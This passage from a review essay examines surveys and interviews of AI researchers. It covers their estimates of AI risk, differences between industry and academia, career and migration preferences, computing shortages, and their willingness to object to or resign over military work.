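Podcast guests aren't a sample of AI researchers, and the arguments people make in public may not be the ones that convinced them. But Koçak and colleagues point to an earlier project with a similar conclusion, in which opposing experts spent months examining one another's views and hardly moved closer together. This is evidence against the theory that sceptics only need to hear the arguments to be persuaded.

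Gates warned about several sources of bias in the 97 interviews. The invitation offered payment and didn't mention safety, but Gates estimated from memory that fewer than 5% of the conference authors accepted. Gates thought those who did were unusually friendly and sociable. Gates also tended to skip some questions with people who rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. One person, who wasn't the interviewer, categorised most of the answers, and nobody checked all of them.

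Politeness probably affected the answers too, as some interviewees may have called an argument valid because the person explaining it was pleasant and was paying them. The interviews are therefore better evidence of which objections researchers have than of how many accept the arguments. They also took place before ChatGPT was released, and someone who expected AGI in 100 years may have changed their mind since.

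### Closeness to the most capable systems

Company researchers work with systems that outsiders haven't seen, which could explain some of the disagreement. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that does AI research, and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked at other companies or non-profits.

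The interviewers asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better and better AI until the process no longer needs people. Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself this way, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought this automation would speed up every other danger and outpace regulators.

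Company and university researchers differed most on how hard it would be to automate research. Most at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path, in which AI gets better at programming and gradually takes over whole research projects. Academics were more likely to expect serious obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce the rare ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. The people least concerned about the risk were mostly academics.

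The interviewees had several explanations for this gap:

- **Experience.** A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had watched AI improve for years and had seen one argument against further progress after another turn out to be false.
- **Culture.** Company staff said that their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. At universities, according to a doctoral student, anyone who raises them risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".
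- **Incentives.** Sceptics pointed out that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. One company researcher said that academics fear losing funding if they talk about such things.
- **Selection.** Some company staff said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for frontier companies.

All four could be true at once, and 25 interviews can't show how much each matters. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their interviewees through other interviewees or contacts from an AI safety training programme. This may have brought in company researchers who worry more than their colleagues do.

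Interviewees' accounts of their colleagues aren't always reliable. A professor from China reported that most people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away. But in the 2023 ESPAI, respondents educated in Asia gave higher estimates of the danger than Europeans and North Americans did. Both findings could be true, since someone can doubt that AI will improve explosively and still fear it for other reasons.

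Larger studies have compared industry with academia, and most found little difference:

| Study | Fieldwork | Industry compared with academia |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | February to March 2022 | About as likely to accept both arguments for concern |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | More worried |
| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | Same median chance of extinction or similar, 5% |
| UCL survey | June to July 2024 | About as likely to name existential risk as the greatest worry |
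| Field | Probably late 2024 | Slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated |
| Field and colleagues | August to September 2025 | Frontier company staff more inclined to take self-improving AI seriously |

Gates cites the 2022 ESPAI result from someone else's analysis without having checked that analysis. Field's comparison includes at most 18 people from industry. The Forecasting Research Institute also found only small differences between the forecasts of the computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts on its panel.

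Only the 2025 interviews separated frontier companies from the rest of industry, where most researchers have no more access to unreleased models than a professor does. It is quite possible that working at a frontier company greatly affects people's views even though working in industry generally has almost no effect. However, the evidence for an effect at frontier companies comes from seven people.

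### People who chose safety work because they were worried

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed the people who were due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, which had been the *median* answer in the 2023 ESPAI. (The summit's question covered all causes, including nuclear war, so the figures aren't directly comparable.)

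These people have studied the subject far more than the average machine-learning researcher, so their estimates arguably deserve more weight. But most people who look into AI risk and decide it is small don't make a career of it, so the survey would have missed them, however carefully they had thought about it.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 AI researchers are very worried, and that 20% of the worried ones go into safety work, compared with 1% of the other 900. Of the 29 people in the safety field, 20 (69%) are then very worried, compared with 10% of all researchers, even though nobody has changed their mind.

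Of the 971 who didn't go into safety, 80 (about 8%) are very worried. So self-selection can explain nearly all of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, but almost none of the disagreement among the rest.

The summit's guests were selected in further ways. One critic complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, and had given them essays promoting some of those ideas before polling them. The organisers accepted that they had selected guests this way, but thought many had probably answered the survey before reading the essays. Another commenter noted that researchers who worry about present-day harms from AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

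Surveys of this community also have the usual problem that many people don't respond. *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* describes an earlier questionnaire sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, of whom 44 responded.

This kind of survey can show how people who are already worried disagree among themselves. Of the 59 at the summit, 43 wanted their community to put more effort into the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average, they slightly favoured putting less effort into the danger of AI itself taking over. That doesn't necessarily mean they thought it was the smaller danger, since they may have felt it already got enough attention.

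### Do jobs shape beliefs, or do beliefs shape job choice?

Critics say that safety researchers' careers depend on AI being dangerous. A similar suspicion is that people who build AI systems have reasons to play the danger down. A researcher whose salary and shares depend on a company's next model would find it uncomfortable to conclude that the model shouldn't exist, and most people like to think their work does some good.

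If this were the main influence on company researchers, they should be less worried than academics. In most of the comparisons above, the two groups are about equally worried, and researchers at frontier companies may be more worried. This counts against the simplest version of the suspicion but doesn't rule out a milder one. Companies may attract people who take advanced AI unusually seriously, and the job may then gradually make them less afraid of it. These two effects could cancel out, so that surveys find company researchers about as worried as academics.

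Incentives can also push company staff towards alarm, since talk of an intelligence explosion makes a company's products sound powerful.

Fifty of Gates's interviewees gave an opinion on the alignment argument and also answered whether they would work on alignment research. Of those who thought the argument valid, 32% were interested or already doing such work, compared with 31% of the others. People mostly wanted to know whether any alignment projects were close to their existing research. Their answers suggest that skills and opportunities affect what people work on at least as much as beliefs do, although Gates had chosen whom to ask.

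Stated interest didn't predict action either. In the follow-up, 12 people said the interview had led them to do something new at work, and none of them were among the 13 who had expressed an interest in alignment research. But a few months is a short time to change a research programme, and it may take extreme worry to make someone change career.

Surveys that question people only once can't show whether beliefs shape job choice or jobs shape beliefs, however many people answer. Researchers would need to ask the same people about their beliefs before and after they change jobs. If beliefs shape job choice, university researchers who later join a frontier company or a safety group should already hold different beliefs from their colleagues before they leave. If jobs shape beliefs, the difference should appear only after the move, and then grow.

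Such a study would also need a comparison group of people who stayed in their jobs, because opinions are shifting across the field. Otherwise, if a researcher left a university for OpenAI in 2024 and had become more worried by 2026, the company might seem to have caused the change, even if the researcher's former colleagues had changed just as much.

People may also change jobs because their views are already changing, which makes it hard to tell whether the new job affected their views. Fellowships and companies turn away many applicants who are nearly as good as those they accept. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff a few years later would come close to an experiment, since both groups wanted the job and chance helped decide who got it.

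The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest to providing suitable data. The institute plans to question its members every month until 2028, and Sarma and colleagues note that questioning the same experts repeatedly makes it possible to track how each person's beliefs change. If the institute also recorded when members changed employer, it could compare their forecasts before and after. However, few members are likely to move between a university and a frontier company in three years, so a study designed for this purpose would have to start with people who are about to choose a job, such as final-year doctoral students.

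## Where do AI researchers want to work, and what do they expect for their own jobs?

Surveys of AI researchers' careers are older and smaller than the surveys about risk. The best known were run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019–20 and in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, and the best recent evidence about careers comes from employment records.

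### What people with new doctorates wanted

CSET ran a survey to study how the United States could attract and keep AI specialists. It identified nearly 3,500 people who had written dissertations on AI at 20 leading American universities, most of them between 2014 and 2018, and found email addresses for 2,325. Of those, 254 (11%) completed the questionnaire between November 2019 and January 2020.

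*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) measured what respondents valued in a job in two ways. Respondents rated nine features of a possible future job as extremely, somewhat or not at all important. They also selected up to five considerations that had mattered most when they chose a job after their doctorate.

Between 64% and 70% of respondents gave the top rating to each of four features of a future job: room to grow, good colleagues, the freedom to follow their own research interests, and interesting technical problems. About half gave it to salary, location and social impact. Family and access to computing power or data came last.

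The same four features were popular when people were asked about the job they had taken, but 63% also picked location, and social impact was less popular than it had been for a future job. People may care more about social impact when they imagine a job than when they accept one, or they may have come to care more about it since taking the job.

Among foreign graduates working in the United States, 61% picked salary as a reason for taking their job, compared with 41% of American citizens. But the two groups gave salary about the same importance when considering a future job.

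CSET also asked each respondent to judge a typical job in two randomly assigned sectors out of six. Universities came first on average across all the features, with large companies a close second. Universities did badly only on salary. Government jobs did worst on growth, colleagues and research freedom. Only 31% of respondents would consider a government job, compared with 68% for a large company and 75% for a university.

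The universities' narrow lead may be due to who answered the survey. Respondents were most likely to consider jobs in the sector they already worked in, and 54% worked in universities. CSET examined the CVs of graduates from top-ranked programmes and found only 34% in universities and 60% in the private sector. University staff were therefore about two and a half times as likely as company staff to be in the sample. Aiken and colleagues suggest that academics may be more willing to answer surveys, and that their email addresses are easier to find.

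### Ratings, rankings and invented job offers

People can rate job features without having to choose between them, and a majority of CSET's respondents rated every feature on the list at least somewhat important.

Asking people to rank their reasons, or to pick a few, forces them to set priorities. For *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank what they looked for in an employer. Most put factors such as pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. The team also asked which companies they had applied to, so it could compare their stated priorities with their applications. But only 129 people answered, few of them were AI researchers, and a student looking for a first job probably needs the money more than someone with a doctorate and several offers.

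A ranking doesn't show how much pay someone would give up for something else. To find that out, a survey team can ask researchers to choose between invented job offers, such as the two below. The points are made up, and the rest of this example explains where such points would come from.

| Feature | Offer A | Points | Offer B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | $150,000 | 0.75 | $400,000 | 2.0 |
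| Publishing | Free to publish | 1.0 | Company decides | 0 |
| Computing power | Four processors | 0 | Thousands of processors | 0.6 |
| Total | | 1.75 | | 2.6 |

If the researcher takes offer B, we don't know whether they chose it for the pay or the computing power. So the team shows each person several pairs of offers and varies the three features at random. In some pairs the well-paid job has almost no computing power, and in others it comes with complete freedom to publish. The team can then estimate from many such choices how much each feature adds to a job's appeal. In this example, every extra $100,000 adds 0.5 points, freedom to publish adds 1 and large computing resources add 0.6.

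The standard model for such data then predicts how many people will choose offer B:

share choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.6 − 1.75)) ≈ 70%

If both jobs paid $150,000, offer B would score only 1.35 and about 40% would take it. Based on the same points, a company that restricts publishing would have to pay about $200,000 a year more to make up for it.

Someone with these preferences could honestly tell CSET that freedom to publish was extremely important, since it is worth as much to them as a very large raise. But the two offers differ in pay by $250,000, or 1.25 points, so pay would still influence the decision more than publishing. Asking how important salary is, without naming amounts, can't reveal the effect of a gap this large. This is probably the main reason people's stated reasons may understate the influence of pay.

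There are other reasons why CSET's survey might understate how much pay matters to AI researchers. People like to think they work for the love of ideas. "Growth opportunities", one of the survey's highest-rated features, could include future raises. And people who cared a lot about money had more reason to join companies, whose staff were less likely to end up in the sample.

Hypothetical offers also have a weakness, because respondents give up nothing by turning down an imaginary $250,000. Neither CSET nor Abdalla and colleagues used such offers.

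### Where researchers went

Employment records show what people did, regardless of the reasons they give. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched people who had published academic papers to US Census Bureau records, and followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021.

The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. "Industry" here means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals. The share of university researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

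Top pay in industry and universities diverged over the same period. In 2001, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers earned at least $595,000 in industry and $301,000 in universities. By 2021, the figures were $1.94 million and $392,000, all in 2015 dollars. The gap in average pay was much smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities, while women averaged $113,000 and $77,000.

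AI researchers who left for industry eventually earned 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the difference was 23%.

Moves to industry increased as pay there took off, but companies also offered more of what CSET's respondents said they wanted, such as interesting technical problems. The timing therefore doesn't show that researchers left for the money, or that CSET's respondents misjudged their own motives. After 2017, the rate at which researchers under 40 left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while the rate for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Those large companies had the most money, but also the most data and computing power. Records of who moved where can't separate these attractions, but surveys using invented job offers can help separate them.

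Some of the people who left universities may not have had much choice. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* questions the common view that companies are poaching professors while new graduates lose interest in academic careers, and suggests that policymakers may have mistaken the cause of the gaps in AI teaching. If universities create few permanent posts, a graduate who would have preferred to become a professor may join a company instead, and the records don't distinguish this from leaving for the money. The records also count doctoral students on a university payroll as academics once they have published a paper, so many of the young people recorded as leaving universities had probably just graduated.

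Few of those who went into industry joined what would now count as a frontier AI company. Quartz's *The non tech companies hiring PhDs from elite AI programs* traced 1,126 people who graduated from the top 20 American AI programmes since 2014 and went to work for publicly traded companies. Google's parent company, Alphabet, hired 290 of them, about a quarter, but only 24 of those went to DeepMind, its specialist AI business. More than a third of the 1,126 worked outside software and the internet.

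Akcigit and colleagues also found that three years after moving to industry, researchers were publishing about 64% fewer papers a year than they would have if they had moved to another university. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, or about a third. This affects every survey that recruits from lists of authors. AI Impacts, for example, invites people who published at particular venues in a single year, so many researchers drop off its list soon after they join a company. Those who stay on it work for employers that still let them publish, and they may be happier with their employers' policies than researchers who can't publish.

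The records stop in 2021, before the boom that followed ChatGPT. Akcigit and colleagues cite news reports from 2025 of a "superstar" market in which leading researchers earn far more than any university could pay. These reports cover a small number of famous people, so they are weak evidence of what most AI researchers earn. None of the studies described here reports how satisfied researchers are with their jobs. A rise in moves to industry could mean that people are unhappy in universities, or just that they are happier elsewhere.

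### Moving to another country

For *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked AI researchers which countries they might move to. The questions were part of the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which went to 3,030 conference authors. Of these, 524 (17%) completed it between 16 September and 13 October.

Respondents ticked every country they thought they had more than a 25% chance of moving to within three years. Among those living outside the United States, 58% ticked the United States. Britain came next with 35%, followed by Canada (28%), Switzerland (25%) and France (16%). China appealed mainly to people who had earned their first degree there, 53% of whom ticked it.

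These are weak statements of intent, since a person with a 30% chance of moving to each of three countries would tick all three but could move to only one. The records do show that the United States attracted many foreign researchers. The share of AI researchers in US industry who were born in the country fell from 51% between 2001 and 2010 to 45% between 2011 and 2021. Their number grew, but the number of researchers from China and India grew faster.

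The reasons people gave for considering a move were:

| Reason | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations | 60% |
| Easy immigration or incentives in the new country | 47% |
| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The survey didn't list pay as an option, so people who would have moved for a higher salary presumably ticked "professional opportunities". This may be one reason nearly everyone ticked it.

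CSET also asked its 254 graduates about migration (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*). Most had stayed in the United States, but 43 had left. Asked for their main reasons in their own words, half of these 43 mentioned family and 23% mentioned immigration problems. When CSET then showed them a list of possible reasons, 33% said the US immigration system had been extremely relevant to their decision, and 59% said it had been at least somewhat relevant. As in the UCL survey, respondents reported more when given a list than when asked an open question.

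Among graduates who weren't citizens of the country where they worked, 60% of those in the United States reported serious difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12% of those in other countries, though that 12% is only about three people out of 24.

On average, the 254 graduates gave themselves a 24% chance of moving to another country within three years. If their estimates were accurate, about 60 of them should have moved by early 2023. CSET could check how many did, which would show how far to trust such answers.

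Both surveys took place before the Covid-19 pandemic. Two thirds of the respondents to the 2019 survey said a country's political climate would affect their decision, so their preferences could easily have changed with the politics of the past seven years. The 2019 ranking of countries is a poor guide to where AI researchers would go now.

### Is the shortage one of people or of computing power?

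In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed researchers in the United States about the common assumption that researchers leave universities because the universities can't afford enough computing power. The survey list, described in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), combined 27,172 authors from 20 leading conferences and journals with 3,894 people whose LinkedIn profiles showed that they worked as AI engineers or in technical jobs at AI start-ups. Including the LinkedIn group was an unusual attempt to reach engineers who don't publish. In total, 410 people completed the questionnaire, 120 of whom worked in industry, and another 123 answered part of it.

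The respondents mostly said they were short of people. Asked about their most significant recent project, 90% said specialised knowledge, talent or skills had been very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of computing power and 51% for unique data. If their project's budget doubled, 52% would spend the extra money first on hiring. About a fifth would first buy computing power, and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

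University and company researchers reported using similar amounts of computing time on their most demanding projects, and they were about equally worried about having enough in future. According to CSET's 2023 summary of the findings, most academics didn't name computing power as a major reason they might leave for industry.

These answers may understate the problem, because researchers choose projects that they can carry out with the computing power they have. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". For someone like this, a shortage limits what they study without ever disrupting a project. However, 43% said that they had never rejected a project for lack of computing power in the past two years, so many researchers did seem to have enough for the work they wanted to do.

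The exceptions were people who already used a lot of computing power, who were a minority in 2022. They were the most worried about running short and more likely to say that a shortage could make them leave a university.

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, a paper from November 2026, reports that the computing power used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. At that rate, it grows about 28-fold in two years. In a 2024 survey the paper cites, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more over the internet. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable models that year, and the research institute Epoch AI found none from a university.

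Academics who study small models may still need more people most of all. But those who want to train models comparable to the leading systems now can't do so at a university, which gives them a strong reason to leave. CSET's finding that academics and company researchers use similar amounts of computing power is the one most likely to be out of date. Another team could check it by repeating the survey, since CSET's *Compute Survey 2022* makes the questionnaire and analysis code public. CSET withheld the individual answers for research ethics reasons, so outsiders can't re-examine the old results in more detail.

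### When could AI do an AI researcher's job?

In ESPAI, AI Impacts asks some respondents when machines could do an AI researcher's job better and more cheaply than a person. The answer matters beyond researchers' own careers because AI that does research could speed up progress in other fields. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought it about as likely as not that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

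In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to take over their own job later than almost any other milestone in the questionnaire. When the milestones are ordered by the year each becomes 50% likely, "AI researcher" comes after all 39 individual tasks, the jobs of truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, and high-level machine intelligence. Only the automation of every occupation comes later.

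This order is as puzzling as the gap between the forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations, since machines that could do every task could do AI research too. The forecast for surgeons has the same problem, so asking about occupations probably makes people give later dates. Professional pride may also have played a part, since people can readily see which parts of someone else's job a machine could do but think of reasons why their own is different. However, a researcher also has to choose problems worth working on and supervise students, and neither was among the 39 tasks.

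Respondents to the 2023 survey skipped one version of this question more often than any other question. About 90% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% for other questions. Perhaps some disliked thinking about their own replacement. The order of the questions may also explain it, since Grace and colleagues asked about four occupations in a row and put "AI researcher" last.

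Respondents to the later surveys gave an earlier date for the automation of their own job, AI researcher, than respondents in 2016 did, but later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople.

Progress since 2023 suggests that even the earlier date is too late. The same respondents expected AI to take much longer to solve old problems in mathematics than it did. They probably made the same mistake about their own field, since it relies on many of the same skills and its results can often be tested quickly on a computer. In the 2025 interviews, most participants from frontier AI companies already saw a fairly clear path to automating their research.

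In the 2024 wave, the typical forecast was 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for machines being able to automate all occupations. If the date for "AI researcher" still falls between the two, these forecasts imply that machines won't be able to replace most people now working in the field for at least another 16 years.

Even an accurate date for when machines could replace researchers wouldn't show whether researchers expect to lose their jobs. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider what will be feasible and ignore whether anyone will adopt it. A company could keep its researchers for years after machines could replace them, or stop hiring graduates long before that because each experienced researcher gets more done with AI. Companies' internal surveys about how AI is changing their staff's daily work come closer to this question. AI Impacts could easily add a question to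 ESPAI about how many junior researchers respondents expect their own team to hire over the next two years, and could check the answers soon afterwards.

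## What work do AI researchers object to, and what would they do about it?

Of the kinds of work that surveys have covered, AI researchers object most to lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose targets and fire on their own once a person has switched them on. In 2019, 58% of the machine-learning researchers asked about these weapons strongly opposed other researchers working on them, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up such research. Surveys about what technology workers have actually done find far fewer resignations.

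### Weapons, surveillance and logistics

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports these figures from a survey of 524 researchers, all authors from the NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The same survey asked which countries they might move to. One in ten won a $250 gift card. Respondents were more likely than a sample of non-respondents to work in academia (80% compared with 68%) and to be doctoral students (33% compared with 20%).

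Each respondent was asked about two of three military uses of AI, chosen at random. Those who opposed researchers in their country working on a use then ticked, from a list, any actions they would take if their own organisation decided to do that research. The table shows results as shares of everyone asked about each use, including people who didn't oppose it and so never saw the list.

| Action | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance for intelligence agencies | Military logistics |
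|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 54.8% | 29.4% | 10.3% |
| Raise concerns with a superior | 50.9% | 28.7% | 8.9% |
| Sign a petition | 45.0% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 30.9% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Join a public protest | 29.2% | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Speak out publicly | 25.3% | 14.2% | 3.2% |
| Speak out anonymously | 24.9% | 13.1% | 3.6% |

About 94 of the roughly 304 people who answered, or about 31%, would resign or threaten to resign over the weapons research. They make up 42% of those who opposed it.

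The survey combined resigning and threatening to resign in a single option, so it is unclear how many of the 94 meant they would leave. Most respondents also worked at universities, where professors who dislike a colleague's weapons project can usually work on something else. Researchers in industry had similar views on the three uses, but the situation in the question is more realistic for them.

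In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's contract for Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that used computer vision to support military operations. Google decided not to renew the contract. In the 2019 survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

### Trust, publishing and safety research

Researchers' low trust in armed forces probably explains some of this opposition. Zhang and colleagues asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The US government scored 0.94 and the Chinese government 0.38.

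Researchers working in the United States rated the US military 0.73, less than half the 1.56 the American public gave it in a 2018 survey with similar questions. Only 56 researchers rated it, but the gap is too large to be sampling error.

OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were the most trusted technology companies, and Facebook was the least trusted American one. These ratings are probably the survey's most dated results, since OpenAI had begun to turn from a non-profit into a business only that March.

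The survey also covered publishing. OpenAI had recently held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for several months because it feared misuse. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" for work that might do harm. They defined this as a discussion of at least an hour that includes the lead and senior authors and could result in them withholding part of the research. Fifty-nine percent agreed.

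Among respondents, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents weren't asked why. Some may have feared misuse, and others may have thought a company should be able to keep a valuable product to itself.

In 2019, 68% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in the 2016 ESPAI survey. Some of that rise may come from a change in the definition. In 2016, safety research meant work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what AI can do, and the examples included long-term existential risk. The 2019 definition was making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which hardly anyone would oppose.

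### How answers depend on the project

In 2020, CSET asked people in industry about working for the US Department of Defense. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) named their report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, after one respondent's reason for accepting such work and another's for refusing it.

The team used LinkedIn to find people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas, so it could reach engineers who had never published a paper. It emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May, and 160 (4%) replied. In general, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with defence funding, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative.

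With so few replies, people who dislike the military could easily be over- or underrepresented. In pilots, the team left national security out of some invitations and saw no clear difference in the response rate. But each pilot went to only 300 people and drew between 9 and 18 replies, too few to detect anything but a huge effect.

In one experiment in the survey, each person read one of five descriptions of a contract that their employer might bid for. Two were about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, and two were about augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective in battle. In each pair, one contract was for the United States alone and the other was with allies. The fifth contract was for office administration.

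| Project | Willing to work on it | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster relief, United States | 86% | 21 |
| Disaster relief, with allies | 81% | 26 |
| Battlefield headsets, United States | 42% | 19 |

Across all five projects, 64% were willing, which implies about 55% for the other two combined. The 42% is eight people out of 19, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 23% to 64%. Even so, Aiken and colleagues found that people were significantly more willing to work on disaster relief than on battlefield projects. Allied involvement made no clear difference.

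The team then asked what people would do if their employer bid for the contract. The most common answers were to express interest in joining the project (36%), do nothing (24%) and avoid working on it (20%). Resigning or threatening to resign was among the least common answers.

This is compatible with the 31% in the 2019 survey, because CSET didn't ask about weapons that choose their own targets. When Zhang and colleagues asked about military logistics, only 2.5% said they would resign or threaten to. In both surveys, people objected more to work that was closer to killing.

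A larger RAND survey of 1,178 software engineers, conducted between December 2020 and April 2021, got similar answers. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), a trade publication, at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares the two surveys and notes that most technology professionals in both were willing to work on defence projects. It is therefore misleading to say that AI workers refuse military work, except for work on autonomous weapons.

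### What people say they did

The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed more than 1,000 technology workers for Doteveryone, a British think tank, in March 2019 (*Industry attitudes to responsible technology*). In *Tech workers call time on moving fast and breaking things*, Doteveryone reports that 28% had seen decisions at work that they felt could harm people or society. Of those, 18% had left their job as a result.

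About 5% of everyone surveyed had left a job over something they thought harmful. Doteveryone calls this "significant numbers", and 5% of an industry is a lot of people, but more than four fifths of those who saw something they thought harmful stayed. The true figure could be higher, because a survey of technology workers misses anyone who has left the industry. It could also be lower, because people often leave jobs for several reasons and may later remember the most honourable one.

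Between May and August 2022, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers for *It's about power* whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did. The researchers found 115 respondents through Twitter, message boards and a programming website's blog, and interviewed 21 of them. Participants volunteered because they had a story to tell, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. Few of the interviewees had worked for a large technology company, though most were building "smart" systems of some kind.

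Military uses were the most common concern (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Three people worried about replacing workers.

Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the employer's business into question. One engineer reported a fault in a safety simulation for construction cranes, and the company promptly investigated and fixed it. When the same engineer objected to rounding map coordinates in a way that would have denied some people insurance, the client wouldn't listen, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another interviewee, who had worked for a payday lender, saw no point in complaining because the only remedy was for the founders to close the company.

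Most people tried something milder than resigning. A machine-learning researcher who was uneasy about software for identifying faces argued that his team was short of staff, and persuaded his managers to build a simpler system that checks whether two pictures show the same person. Some people deliberately did poor work. Others asked to move to another project, which was easiest for senior people at organisations with plenty of other work.

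Many found it easier to turn down a job than to leave one, but refusing didn't always stop the work. One person who declined a contract learned that the company had hired someone else, and thought it might have been better to accept and do the job badly. In another case, the client cancelled the project after a contractor resigned.

The interviewees described several things that stopped them from acting:

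- **Money.** People with families to support or little in savings felt they had no choice. One man could afford to leave because he had received life insurance money after his father's death.
- **Visas.** Foreign workers in the United States on an employer-sponsored visa may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly.
- **Reputation.** Some feared bad references. A director told one interviewee, who worked in the aid sector, that his career there was "pretty much over".
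- **Managers.** Hostile managers put people off, but so did friendly ones, because it is awkward to accuse someone you like. One interviewee found it easier to object when he worked remotely.

### Why stated intentions predict resignations poorly

In the Google protest, 3,000 people signed a letter and, according to Aiken and colleagues, "several resigned". Even if "several" meant thirty, that would be only 1% of those who signed. But Google gave up the contract, so anyone who had planned to leave if it was renewed no longer had a reason to.

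In a hypothetical organisation of 1,000 researchers, 310 honestly say that they would resign or threaten to if it began research on autonomous weapons. The organisation then accepts a contract for software that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs.

1. Half of the 310 hear about the contract and see a connection with weapons, which leaves 155.
2. Managers satisfy two thirds of those by moving them to other projects or promising limits on how the customer uses the software, which leaves about 52.
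3. Half of those can't afford to leave or need the job for a visa, which leaves 26.

With these made-up fractions, 2.6% of the staff resign, although nobody lied in the survey. There is some evidence for each step. Only 17% of CSET's respondents always knew who was funding their projects. Only a minority trusted American technology companies in general, but more than three quarters trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, so many would probably accept their managers' reassurances. Widder and colleagues' interviews show how money and visas keep people in their jobs.

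Some respondents will also exaggerate, because ticking "resign" commits them to nothing and makes a good impression. In Gates's interviews, too, people's stated interest in alignment research didn't predict whether they acted on it.

Counting resignations is a poor measure of objections. People who strongly object to military work tend not to join companies that do it, so they never have to resign over it. Publicised departures, like those from leading AI companies in 2026, also don't show how many colleagues considered leaving but stayed.

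It would help to ask researchers more specifically whether they would leave a project, threaten to resign or resign. Abdalla and colleagues asked computer science students a similar question about companies whose products might invade privacy or be used for surveillance. Students could say that they would avoid only the teams directly involved, or that they wouldn't apply to such a company at all.

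### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Someone thinking of objecting will want to know whether colleagues agree. One person interviewed by Widder et al. felt "like an outcast" for having concerns at all. If many people at a company privately object to a project but each thinks they are alone, they may all stay silent.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) tested how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, know one another's opinions. The survey ran in May and June 2022 and targeted people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 5% of them (327 people) answered. Respondents heard about the survey mainly through Twitter, mailing lists and word of mouth.

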